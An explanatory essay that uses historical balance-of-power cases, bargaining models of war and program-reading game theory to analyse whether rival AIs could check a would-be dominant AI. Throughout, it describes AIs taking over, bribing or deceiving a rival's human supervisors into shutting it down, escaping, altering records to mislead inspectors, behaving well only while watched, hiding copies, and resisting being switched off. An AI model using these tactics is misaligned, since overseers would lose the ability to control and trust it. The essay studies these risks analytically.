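Europe is the usual historical example. Several rulers tried to dominate it between 1495 and 1815, and all failed. Napoleon came closest, largely because his enemies kept fighting him separately. Prussia stayed out of the war in 1805 while he beat Austria and Russia, and Austria stayed out in 1806 while he beat Prussia. In 1813 Russia, Prussia and Austria fought him together, with British funding, and won. The next year the four allies signed a treaty at Chaumont in which each promised to field 150,000 soldiers and not to make a separate peace, and Napoleon abdicated within weeks.

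The opposite happened in ancient China. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) compares Europe with the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BC, which also sent envoys, formed alliances and went to war to stop one another's expansion. This worked for more than three centuries, and each state that tried to dominate the others eventually failed. Then Qin, a state on the western edge that had long been one of the weaker powers, conquered all six of its main rivals. Hui adds that one power also came to dominate in classical Greece, the ancient Middle East, ancient India and the classical Maya world. Scholars who expect a balance to form almost automatically have generalised from Europe.

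Even in Europe, alliances may only partly explain why the balance of power lasted for centuries. Hui argues that it also lasted because the early contenders, France and the Habsburgs, were too badly organised to hold their conquests for long. They hired mercenaries, borrowed on ruinous terms and sold public offices, which kept them constantly close to bankruptcy. Qin, by contrast, had drafted its own population, taxed it directly and promoted officials on merit. When revolutionary France adopted similar methods, it soon overran much of the continent.

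*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post about a review of four scholarly books, is similarly sceptical. It concludes that the evidence refutes the stronger versions of the theory, though a weak version might hold.

An AI that won a war would probably resemble Qin more than the Habsburgs. Qin could absorb its rivals whole because they already had working bureaucracies, which it turned into its own prefectures and counties. An AI that captured a data centre might start running copies of itself there the same day. Defeat could also be more final for an AI than for a European state. In *Rethinking the Dynamics of International Politics in Early Modern Europe* (2010), Hui observes that few European wars were total and that losers usually rejoined the system. Prussia lost about half its territory in 1807 but helped to defeat Napoleon six years later. A victor could delete a defeated AI, so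 it could not join a later alliance.

### Could AIs hold an alliance together?

Rivals have to notice a threat while they can still stop it. Qin began its reforms in 356 BC and presented them as an attempt to regain its old place among the great powers. For decades another state, Qi, looked more dangerous. Qin encouraged the other states to attack Qi, and an alliance crushed it in 284 BC. Qin was clearly the main threat only after that, when its other rivals were much weaker too. Revolutionary France alarmed its neighbours sooner because its methods were so new.

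A rival AI could estimate how much hardware the leader has from its purchases of chips and electricity. Better software is easier to hide, since a company can use a new model internally before anyone outside sees it. A leader that grew mainly by improving its software might therefore look like an ordinary competitor for a long time, as the Chinese state of Qin did.

Rivals who see the threat may still leave the fighting to others. In the example, the alliance of four can spare any one member. It still has 50 per cent without one of the AIs that hold 20, and 55 per cent without one of those that hold 15. Each AI does best if the other three stop the leader without its help, but if all of them reason this way, nobody stops it. Hui counts 51 wars of expansion that Qin started after 356 BC, and allies responded together to only eight. Qin won 47 of the 51. Its six rivals spent much of the period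 attacking one another, and in 279 BC one of them, Zhao, agreed to a peace that left Qin free to invade Chu.

AIs might do better than the Chinese states at sharing the work. They could exchange messages in seconds, and they might be able to check that each ally was contributing if they could inspect one another's systems. But greater intelligence alone wouldn't stop an AI from waiting for others to fight, because it may be reasoning correctly that waiting serves its interests.

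The leader can also try to bribe its rivals one at a time. In 312 BC, Qi and Chu were both stronger than Qin and were allied against it. Qin offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to break the alliance. He accepted, but Qin gave him only 6. He retaliated with two badly planned campaigns. Both failed, Qi did not help him, and he lost two cities and 600 *li* of his own land.

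In the AI example, if the leader bribes a rival that holds 20 per cent, each side has 50 per cent. If the two partners won and divided everything in proportion to their original strength, the leader would have 60 per cent and its partner 40, and no one would be left to help the partner if the leader attacked it. A rival that thinks ahead should therefore refuse the bribe unless the leader can bind itself not to attack later. Better ways of making binding promises would strengthen alliances but also make bribes more attractive.

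An AI could also bribe the people who supervise a rival, or deceive them into shutting it down. Qin did something similar after an alliance under a single commander defeated it in 247 BC and pushed it back to the Yellow River. It paid officials in Wei, the commander's home state, to spread a rumour that he wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him and the alliance dissolved.

All of this takes time, and the leader may be growing faster than its rivals. Suppose the leader's power grows by 10 per cent a month and everyone else's by 5 per cent. The two AIs with 20 per cent each can together outweigh the leader for about six months, and all four rivals can for about 18. If the leader's power doubles every month instead, the four can outweigh it for less than six weeks.

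Wu is optimistic about this race because a new discovery doesn't give its owner power at once. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States did not test a bomb until July 1945, and even then it did not gain control of the world. Competitors can use such a delay to make the same discovery, and Wu thinks they usually need less time to block a takeover than the leader needs to carry one out. The nuclear case only partly supports this. The Soviet Union did not test its own bomb until 1949, so the United States had four years in which it could have tried to prevent that test, and an AI that wanted to dominate might use such a lead more aggressively.

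Alliances therefore seem likely to stop an AI that has a modest lead, grows slowly and threatens all its rivals at once. A leader with the same share of power would be more dangerous if it made one small gain at a time.

### The case for several AIs over one

With several AIs, one AI's mistake need not ruin everything. Wu imagines asking an AI to make people happy, and the AI deciding to keep everyone on drugs, as in *Brave New World*. Nothing could correct that AI if it ruled alone, but if it were one of several, the others could punish it or shut it down under rules set beforehand, and the threat of this might restrain it. Having several AIs also allows a second attempt. If the first very capable AI has bad goals but cannot take over, its builders can study what went wrong and build a better one.

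However, having more AIs also raises the chance that at least one is dangerous. Suppose each AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile. With a single AI in charge, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. With five, the chance that at least one is hostile is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, but the chance that three or more are hostile is less than 1 per cent. Five AIs are therefore much safer than one if a hostile AI needs a majority on its side to do lasting damage, but much more dangerous if it can do that damage alone. The case for several AIs depends heavily on whether defence is easier than attack.

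It also depends on whether their faults are independent. Companies train their models on similar data with similar methods, so all five AIs might share a flaw. In the extreme case, either all of them are hostile or none is, and the risk returns to 10 per cent. Wu himself expects repeated selection during development to give different AIs a similar drive to avoid being switched off. Such rivals might stop one another from taking over, but they would have no reason to oppose something they all want.

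### How competition could wear values away

Even if no AI conquers the others, competition may change what they all care about. As Bostrom feared, AIs that devote no resources to helping people may outgrow those that do, and the helpful ones may stop helping so they can keep up.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, distinguishes two versions of this worry, one of which is a race that everybody would rather not run, such as an arms race. The rivals can escape it if they can make and keep an agreement, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will help them do so.

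The problem is harder when the rivals have nothing to gain from an agreement. AI researchers sometimes make the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that an AI with good aims can copy any strategy that works for its competitors and differ from them only in how it finally uses its resources. An AI whose goal is to make people happy and one whose goal is to make paperclips could build the same factories and win the same wars, and so be equally competitive.

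Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning up a whole galaxy lets an AI reach the next one 1 per cent faster. The paperclip maker wouldn't do it, because it wants the galaxy's material for paperclips, but the locust would, and so would win the race. The locust has no reason to agree to slow down, because it wants to burn resources quickly.

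Good aims could also handicap an AI in more ordinary ways. It might refuse to lie, or have to protect human beings, who are easy to harm. It might spend effort making sure its successors keep its values, while a rival doesn't care what values its successors have. A rival that never considers whether its strategy causes suffering also saves time.

A few strong AIs could find it easier than a large crowd would to agree on stopping a locust while it is small. A locust that started with 1 per cent of all power and grew by 10 per cent a month, while everyone else grew by 5, would need about eight years to match the rest combined. But stopping locusts means controlling which new agents may exist, how fast they may grow and perhaps where they may settle. Carlsmith compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He thinks the best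 futures probably require some control of this kind, but that it could also lead to tyranny or stagnation. If the AIs set up an authority that none of them could resist, that authority would be a singleton, and the balance of power would have ended.

Opinions differ on how much is at stake. A reader replying to Carlsmith put the chance that defenders will have the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, and reasoned that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. That figure rests on a guess about wars between civilisations that do not exist, and Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about such wars. He also thinks a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds, because locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious.

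### Whether competition could preserve values

Millidge doubts that fierce competition leaves only identical agents bent on growth. Plankton compete intensely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. When one species spreads, others gain more by specialising against it, and species with unrelated strategies then do better. Similarly, if one AI design ran on a third of the world's computers, attackers would have a strong reason to look for its weaknesses, which could leave an opening for different designs.

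This kind of variety doesn't have to include anything people value, and Millidge grants that plankton presumably have no values. Frequency-dependent selection preserves differences that help an agent compete, so if concern for people only uses up resources, being rare won't keep it from dying out.

Millidge's second argument is that competition also produced human kindness. A group whose members help one another can defeat people who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. AIs might come to cooperate for the same reasons if they have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. A world with a few evenly matched AIs could satisfy these conditions better than one with a clear leader.

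Several replies published with the talk dispute how far this goes. One argues that AIs may have better options than friendship. An AI that acquires more chips can fill them with copies of itself, and so need allies less. The same reply distinguishes caring about a friend for their own sake from cooperating out of habit because it is useful. People easily drop such habits when they stop being useful, as a child stops asking a parent for lifts once that no longer works. An AI that had learned to cooperate out of habit could turn on its allies just as readily when circumstances changed.

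Another commenter accepts that AIs might develop trust and reputations but sees no reason to expect them to extend these to people. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, the commenter argues, but a world containing only companies would still be dead. A broader objection is that no natural force, including competition, systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agrees, saying that competition can produce goodness, as he thinks it did in human evolution, but doesn't always, and that cooperation among AIs needn't involve humans. One reply to him is that human cooperation may have arisen among beings of similar power, and that the way people have treated other species is discouraging.

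## When rival AIs would fight and when they would settle

A war between AIs would destroy data centres and power stations that the winner could have used. Whatever division of resources the war produced, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting. For the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the central puzzle about war between states is what stops rational rivals from finding a settlement that both would prefer.

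In his model, A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and each side loses *c* whoever wins. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c* to A on average, and 1 − *p* − *c* to B. Suppose two AIs dispute the capacity of a large data centre, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both do better with any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7.

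Superior strength doesn't cause war in this model. If A's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, the range of settlements both sides prefer to war moves to between 0.7 and 0.9, so A gets a larger share without attacking. The lack of a central authority isn't enough to explain war either, because both sides still lose something by fighting even when nobody forbids it. Something else must keep them from settling. Fearon finds three possible obstacles: private information that each side has reason to lie about, goods that can't be divided, and commitment problems.

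The model assumes that neither side prefers a gamble to a sure thing of equal average value, but an AI might. If A's task needs at least 90 per cent of the data centre, a guaranteed 70 per cent is worth nothing to A, and it may prefer a 60 per cent chance of getting everything.

### Private information

If A doesn't know how much B will accept, it may do better to risk war than to make a safe demand. Suppose A can make one demand, which B must accept or fight. A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that war would cost B 0.1 and a 60 per cent chance that it would cost B 0.3. B will accept a demand of 0.7 in either case, but will accept 0.9 only if its cost is 0.3. If A demands 0.9, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting that amount and a 40 per cent chance of a war worth 0.5 to A, for an average of 0.74. That is more than the 0.7 it could get without risking war.

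B could announce that it would lose little by fighting, but it would say so whether or not this was true, so A learns nothing. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders expected Russia to bluster and gave such warnings little weight. Mobilising troops is more convincing, because a side that did not want to fight would be reluctant to do it. But mobilising also makes war more likely.

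A side may also hide its strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia was confident of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan's leaders knew how much their army had improved and where Russia was weak. Sharing this might have won them concessions, but Russia had no reason to believe claims without proof, and explaining their plan of attack could have spoiled it. An AI that had found a flaw in a rival's software would face the same choice, since proving the flaw existed would let the rival repair it.

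Current models do not always do what they announce. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) pitted language models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. At low levels of escalation, a Claude model's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. At the middle level, its actions went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time. A rival that had learned to trust its signals when little was at stake would have underestimated it later. The games involved no real losses, but they suggest that an AI's record in small disputes may be a poor guide to how it will act in a large one.

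The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a conflict between AIs and people. He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory, and there have been no AI wars to learn from. AIs also behave unpredictably in new situations, and they may draw different conclusions than people do from the same evidence. Two AIs with similar training might draw the same conclusions, but the other problems would still apply to them.

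### Indivisible goods

Two AIs could split a data centre's capacity in almost any proportion, but perhaps only one can control its security system. Fearon's historical example of a dispute over something indivisible is the quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. He finds indivisibility a less compelling explanation for war than the other two, because in principle the loser could accept money or a concession on another matter. The rivals could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts.

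A lottery works only if the loser respects the result. A comment on Wei Dai's post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* gives the example of a country with a 90 per cent chance of conquering its neighbour. The two could roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting. But if the stronger country loses the roll, it can attack anyway and still has a 90 per cent chance of winning, so agreeing to the roll raises the neighbour's chance of defeat from 90 to 99 per cent. Powell (2006) likewise argues that the problem of indivisible goods is really a commitment problem.

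### Commitment problems

Suppose A and B share a resource worth 1 in each of ten periods. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 once, and the winner takes everything that remains. B has a 40 per cent chance of winning today. Next period A will finish training a much better model, and B's chance will drop to 10 per cent and stay there.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.1, or 3.9. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole first period, worth 1. A can then expect 0.9 × 9 − 0.1, or 8.0, from fighting for the remaining nine periods, so it will not settle for less than 8.0, which leaves at most 1.0 for B. B can therefore get no more than 2.0 in total from peace, so it attacks.

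| | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Peace without a binding treaty | at least 8.0 | at most 2.0 |
| A binding treaty | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Both would prefer the treaty to war. But suppose the treaty gives B 0.4 in every period. Once A's new model is ready, A can expect 5.4 from keeping the treaty and 8.0 from fighting. So even if A sincerely promises restraint today, B would be right not to rely on the promise.

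Neither side in this example is mistaken about the other's strength or aims. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it would have to accept much worse terms once A was stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. German leaders had a similar fear of Russia's growing army in 1914. Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself.

A slower shift in power would be less dangerous. If B's chance of winning fell by three percentage points a period, from 40 per cent in the first to 13 per cent in the tenth, A could keep the peace without a treaty by giving B 0.67 in the first period, 0.61 in the second, and a little less each time until B got 0.03 in the last. At every stage B would do as well by accepting as by fighting, and A would end up with 6.1. Goldstein worries that AIs will not gain power this gradually, because new abilities sometimes appear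 suddenly as developers enlarge a model.

A could also limit its own gains. In the example, a peaceful division exists as long as B's chance of winning stays at or above 32 per cent, so A might hand over some of its chips to keep B strong enough. European states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals matching gains for this reason. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a country whose AI systems would let it overpower others, and suggests writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules those systems follow. However, training sometimes fails to make AIs follow their rules, and countries still lack reliable ways to prove to each other how their systems will behave.

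An advantage from striking first creates another commitment problem. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins 75 per cent of the time if it strikes first and 45 per cent if B does, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A will attack unless its share is at least 0.65, and B will attack if A's share is more than 0.55, so no division keeps both from attacking. Fearon doubts that this often causes war on its own, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. A smaller first-strike advantage still narrows the range of possible deals, which makes the other obstacles harder to overcome.

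Some concessions give the side that receives them more power to demand others. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. Goldstein expects similar trouble in bargaining over whether an AI may improve itself and whether its rival may switch it off. Computing capacity looks easier to bargain over. Fearon notes that rivals can avoid war over a source of power if they can transfer it in pieces small enough to change the odds of winning only slightly. AIs could hand over chips a few at a time.

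If war does begin, the two sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. A side that holds back alone gets 0, while its opponent gets 0.3. Holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies have used obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, to predict each other's restraint. Goldstein fears that AIs and people would have few such boundaries in common, since AIs may have no cities or civilians to protect. Two AIs might find shared boundaries more easily, for instance by sparing each other's backup copies.

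Goldstein suggests making AIs' abilities easier to measure, slowing their growth, and giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica. He also suggests trade and a place for AIs in democratic institutions. Most of these measures would make war less attractive or less likely, but they wouldn't make promises binding. AIs might have ways to bind themselves to promises that people lack.

### Reading each other's programs

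B could trust A's promise if it could read A's program and see that A would keep it. Researchers in open-source game theory study this possibility, often with the prisoner's dilemma. In a common version, two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0, so both have reason to defect and they end up with 1 each.

The result changes if each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, CliqueBot, which Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, so neither has a reason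 to switch. Economists call such a pair a program equilibrium.

CliqueBot is too strict for most rivals, because it defects against a program that behaves identically but has one extra comment in its code. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is more flexible. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects unless it finds one. No opponent can exploit it, since it never cooperates with a program that is going to defect.

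Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, provided they can search for long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it does so itself. It follows from their code that if a short enough proof of their cooperation exists, they will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove a statement of this form can also prove that they cooperate. Each copy then finds that proof and cooperates.

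According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), programs that condition their behaviour on each other's code can in theory sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, even if the players meet only once. If A and B could use such programs, they could sustain the 6.0 and 4.0 treaty. They could also sustain other divisions, so they would still have to choose one.

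That choice could itself lead to war. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments also helps with extortion and brinkmanship. In the data-centre dispute, A could bind itself to fight unless it got 0.7, while B bound itself to fight unless it got 0.5. These demands add up to 1.2, so they would have to fight a war that neither wanted.

Rivals may be able to cooperate with only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues gave programs such information in prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that more transparency made more cooperation possible. Even very capable AIs may need some arrangement of this kind to cooperate. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), stronger reasoners defected more readily in games played only once. *CoopEval* (2026) tested repeated play, reputation, mediators and binding contracts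 as ways to sustain cooperation among language models.

AIs have become much better at reading short programs. In a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to predict whether each of 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

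Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs for repeated games in which each agent could see the code its opponent had used in the previous round. They told some agents to deceive their opponents where this would help. Those agents tried feints but did not do much better than their opponents. This result is encouraging, but a few pages of Python are far easier to read than the billions of numbers in a large model. An error rate of 12 per cent would also be alarming if one wrong prediction could lose a war.

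### What an inspection could miss

An AI might show its rival the wrong program. In an exchange quoted in *Proof of Collusion*, one participant imagines an AI that writes a copy of DupocBot, presents it as its own source code, and defects once the other side cooperates. The proofs about DupocBot would all be correct, but a different program would be choosing the AI's actions. A second proof would have to show that the program the AI presents is the one making its decisions.

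That proof depends on hardware. The exchange suggests combining sealed areas on chips, start-up checks that block unapproved software, and audits of the factories that make the chips. *How could AIs see each other's source code?* describes a more direct method, in which one AI attaches a probe to the other's processor, copies its memory and works out what the program does. It calls this a hard, unsolved problem. Rivals would also have to trust the probe, which the processor's owner might have built along with the processor.

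Even more simply, A could cheat by hiding a copy of itself. It could open one data centre to B's inspectors, pass every test, and keep another copy running in a country they never visit. A commenter on *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that having a body makes it easier to punish people who break agreements, because it is hard for them to hide from a government. A program that can copy itself anywhere might hide much more easily. An inspection treaty would therefore have to cover nearly all the hardware on which a useful copy could run.

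An AI could also behave well only while its rival was inspecting it. The rival might detect this by examining the AI's internal workings, but an AI more capable than its inspector could know better which signs to hide. Inspection therefore seems most promising between AIs of similar ability and least reliable when one is pulling ahead, which is when the weaker side most needs a binding treaty.

### Merging and joint successors

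Two AIs could avoid some of these problems by replacing themselves with a single new AI. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with not knowing everything about each other. Merging saves much of this effort, but the merged company must stop employees from pursuing their own interests. AIs could merge by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then giving it all their information and property. This third AI would be a joint successor, meaning an AI that several AIs build together to carry out or enforce their agreement.

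Dai's main argument is that the two AIs need to verify only the successor, and only while building it. This seems easier than finding out what an existing AI is running, because both can watch every step from the beginning. They could also make the handover safer by having the successor act entirely for A if A transferred its property and B did not, so B would gain nothing by withholding its property. Dai thought that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily in this way until it became a singleton.

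Writing the successor's goals is hard because giving weight to both AIs' goals doesn't guarantee a compromise. Suppose each unit of resources is worth the same to A as to B, however much they already have, and the successor gives their goals weights of 0.6 and 0.4. It scores 0.6 for every unit it gives A and 0.4 for every unit it gives B, so it gives everything to A. A commenter on Dai's later post raises a related worry, that the successor might ignore whichever goal was harder to achieve. If A and B instead valued each extra unit less as they got more, the same weights could produce a compromise. With logarithmic values, the successor would divide the resources 60 to 40. The AIs could also fix the shares directly, but then they would have to foresee more of what might happen later.

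Merging also requires AIs to know their own goals well enough to write them down. Another commenter doubts that they could, because a neural network's goals may be spread through it and hard to extract. Dai replies that AIs might need only to isolate the parts of their networks that hold their goals. AIs whose goals were easy to separate would then have an advantage, since they could merge. This is possible, but it assumes that an AI with easily separated goals can be about as capable as its competitors.

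An AI's relationship with its principal may also prevent a merger. Dai's later post gives the example of an AI that lets a human shut it down or change it. Such an AI apparently could not merge with one that refuses human control, because the successor cannot both obey and refuse the same order. Dai fears that controllable AIs would then lose out to AIs that can merge freely.

AIs that cannot build a successor could each rewrite themselves to pursue a shared goal. They might ask a trusted third party to check that all of them had done so. Dai notes that this process could stop when only two large groups remained, because no third party would be left to check them.

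### The Consensus-1 bargain

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which three AIs settle their conflict by building a joint successor. Elara-3 works for the United States. Deep-2, a Chinese model, and Agent-4, which escaped from an American company, have their own goals. By December 2027, Deep-2 and Agent-4 secretly control many weapons. They had recently estimated their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and they expect to fall further behind as the United States uses its greater computing power. Like B in the ten-period example, they have a reason to act before they become weaker.

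Deep-2 and Agent-4 offer Elara-3 a deal. Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth, and the three will divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese leadership.

The weaker side therefore gets three-quarters of space. If it still has a 10 per cent chance of winning, Elara-3 has a 90 per cent chance. Under Fearon's model, Elara-3 would then accept a quarter only if the harm from war were as bad for it as losing at least 0.65 of everything at stake, since 0.9 − 0.65 is 0.25. In the scenario, Elara-3 accepts because it cares about the people a war would kill and prefers a smaller certain share to a risk of losing everything. For the same reasons, an AI that cares less about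 destruction could get better terms in other disputes.

The three AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce both a public arms-control treaty between governments and the secret division of space. Consensus-1 is to run on most of the world's AI chips, and new chips will be unable to run anything else. It would then be strong enough to stop any of the three from breaking the deal.

Making enough of these chips takes nearly a year. Until then, the AIs have no enforcer and rely on measures that inspectors can check by eye. Governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between many of the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new model. The United States carries out mass surveillance to stop Agent-4 from building up more biological weapons. Intelligence agencies hope that undeclared computers make up less than 5 per cent of the total. Agent-4 and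 Deep-2 stay ready to attempt a takeover if the treaty fails.

The scenario also shows how mutual inspection could go wrong. Earlier in the story, the US government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other for hidden goals. Agent-4 has already altered its records, and it draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is hostile, but human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president orders Agent-4's shutdown anyway. By then Chinese hackers have stolen a copy with Agent-4's help, and the stolen copy soon copies itself to computers around the world.

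The AI Futures Project itself doubts the ending, saying the treaty "could break down at any time". The scenario's main author thinks the treaty could plausibly hold or fail, and he wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. The interim measures work in the story only because people had invested in them beforehand.

Even in the successful ending, the AIs are not fully sure that Consensus-1 has the goals they meant to give it. A mistake would be hard to correct once Consensus-1 controlled most of the world's chips. The AIs might also have different aims for it, and the most capable of them could build in a preference for itself that the others would miss. The AI Futures Project describes a similar failure among human leaders, who trust Consensus-1 because they are far less intelligent than the AIs that designed it.

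Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, finds the events a little too fast and too optimistic. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have followed. The main author also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. He does not know whether those problems reflect something about the world or only his own lack of imagination.

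## Voting among AIs

Three AIs can negotiate until each accepts the terms, as they do in the story of Consensus-1. Among a hundred AIs this would be slow, and any one of them could hold up the deal to demand a better share. A majority vote avoids the problem because only a little over half the members have to agree.

Suppose a hundred agents share a data centre and vote by 51 to 49 that emergencies should get capacity first. Before the next vote, the losing side makes three copies of its members and wins by 52 to 51. The other side can respond with copies of its own, and this continues until one side runs out of hardware. The result therefore depends on which side can run the most copies. The copies also use up the capacity that the agents were trying to share.

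AIs that can copy themselves could multiply faster than human voters. In *Ideas wanted*, a forum discussion of democracy among copied minds, one commenter notes that parents can pass on their values but must wait 18 years before their children vote. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that digital minds could outnumber people within a fraction of a lifetime. If each had a vote, the minds that copied themselves most would control welfare payments and property law. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

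Regulators could ration copying permits, or require a deposit large enough to support the new copies. They might also give illegal copies less political power than similar minds, to remove the advantage of making them. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* proposes that anyone who makes an illegal copy should have their own legal rights transferred to it. Another commenter replies that a copied mind has no reason to care more about the original than about the copy. An agent that only wants to win a vote would lose nothing by handing its rights to a copy with the same goal.

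### Who gets a vote

Instead of policing copies, the agents could stop giving each instance a vote. Suppose a company runs 60 agents, a hospital 25 and a grid operator 15. The company and the hospital use the same model, and the grid operator uses a different one. The company owns 30 per cent of the computing power, the hospital 10 and the grid operator 60. The company opposes giving emergencies priority, and the other two support it.

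| What carries a vote | For | Against | Who gains from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each instance | 40 | 60 | Whoever can afford the most copies |
| Each principal | 2 | 1 | Principals that run few agents |
| Each group of copies | 1 | 1 | Users of rare models |
| Each certified identity | Depends on the registrar | Depends on the registrar | Whoever controls registration |
| Each unit of computing power | 70 | 30 | The grid operator, which can win every vote alone |

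If each principal has one vote, a company gets the same say whether it runs 60 agents or 6,000. This favours households and small firms. But a company could set up subsidiaries and claim a vote for each. An AI without a principal, such as one that has escaped from its developer, gets no vote and so has less reason to respect the result. The rule also relies on agents being loyal. If thousands of them secretly shared a goal of their own, they could cast their principals' votes for it.

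A group of copies could share one vote. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines a society of "ems", simulated human brains that run on computers and reproduce by copying. He calls all the ems descended from one human a clan (*Robin Hanson's Ems*, blog post, 2016). He expects most ems to descend from a few hundred highly productive people (interview with Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*). If each clan had one vote, a few hundred votes would cover most of the population, and a clan of a billion would have the same say as a clan of a thousand.

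That seems reasonable if the members of a clan want the same things, but in the data-centre example they don't. The 85 agents that share a model first vote among themselves, and the company's 60 outvote the hospital's 25, so the group's vote doesn't reflect the hospital's view. Someone also has to decide when a retrained model counts as a new group, since a developer could release many slight variants to collect votes.

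Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. An agent that makes three copies would then have a quarter of a vote, as would each copy. Copying doesn't change the total number of votes, and copies that come to disagree can vote differently. But after ten rounds of doubling, each copy has 1/1,024 of a vote, so agents that people often copy because they are useful would have almost no individual say. It is also unclear how large a vote to give a model that someone trains from scratch.

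Another suggestion in *Ideas wanted* is to let copies vote only after they have had time to become different from the original, but an agent that planned ahead could get around this by making its copies early. Requiring a fixed amount of difference might not work either; one commenter thinks it would be too easy to fake.

All these rules require someone to know which agents are separate. John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, studied this problem in *The Sybil Attack*, which considers networks whose members know each other only through messages. A Sybil attack is one in which a single member poses as many. The network can require every supposed member to solve a hard computational puzzle at the same moment, but a member with 50 times the minimum computing power can still pass as 50 members. If the tests are held at different times, even a weak member can pass as any number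 by taking them one after another.

Existing members could vouch for newcomers instead. But if a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, any five dishonest members can admit as many fake identities as they like. Douceur concludes that large networks need a trusted authority to certify identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that this usually involves manual or in-person checks, and that the authority must also find and cancel stolen identities. An AI can't attend in person, so a registrar would probably have to check its hardware or its owner. AIs that chose voting to avoid a central ruler would still depend on a central registrar, which could decide elections by choosing whom to register.

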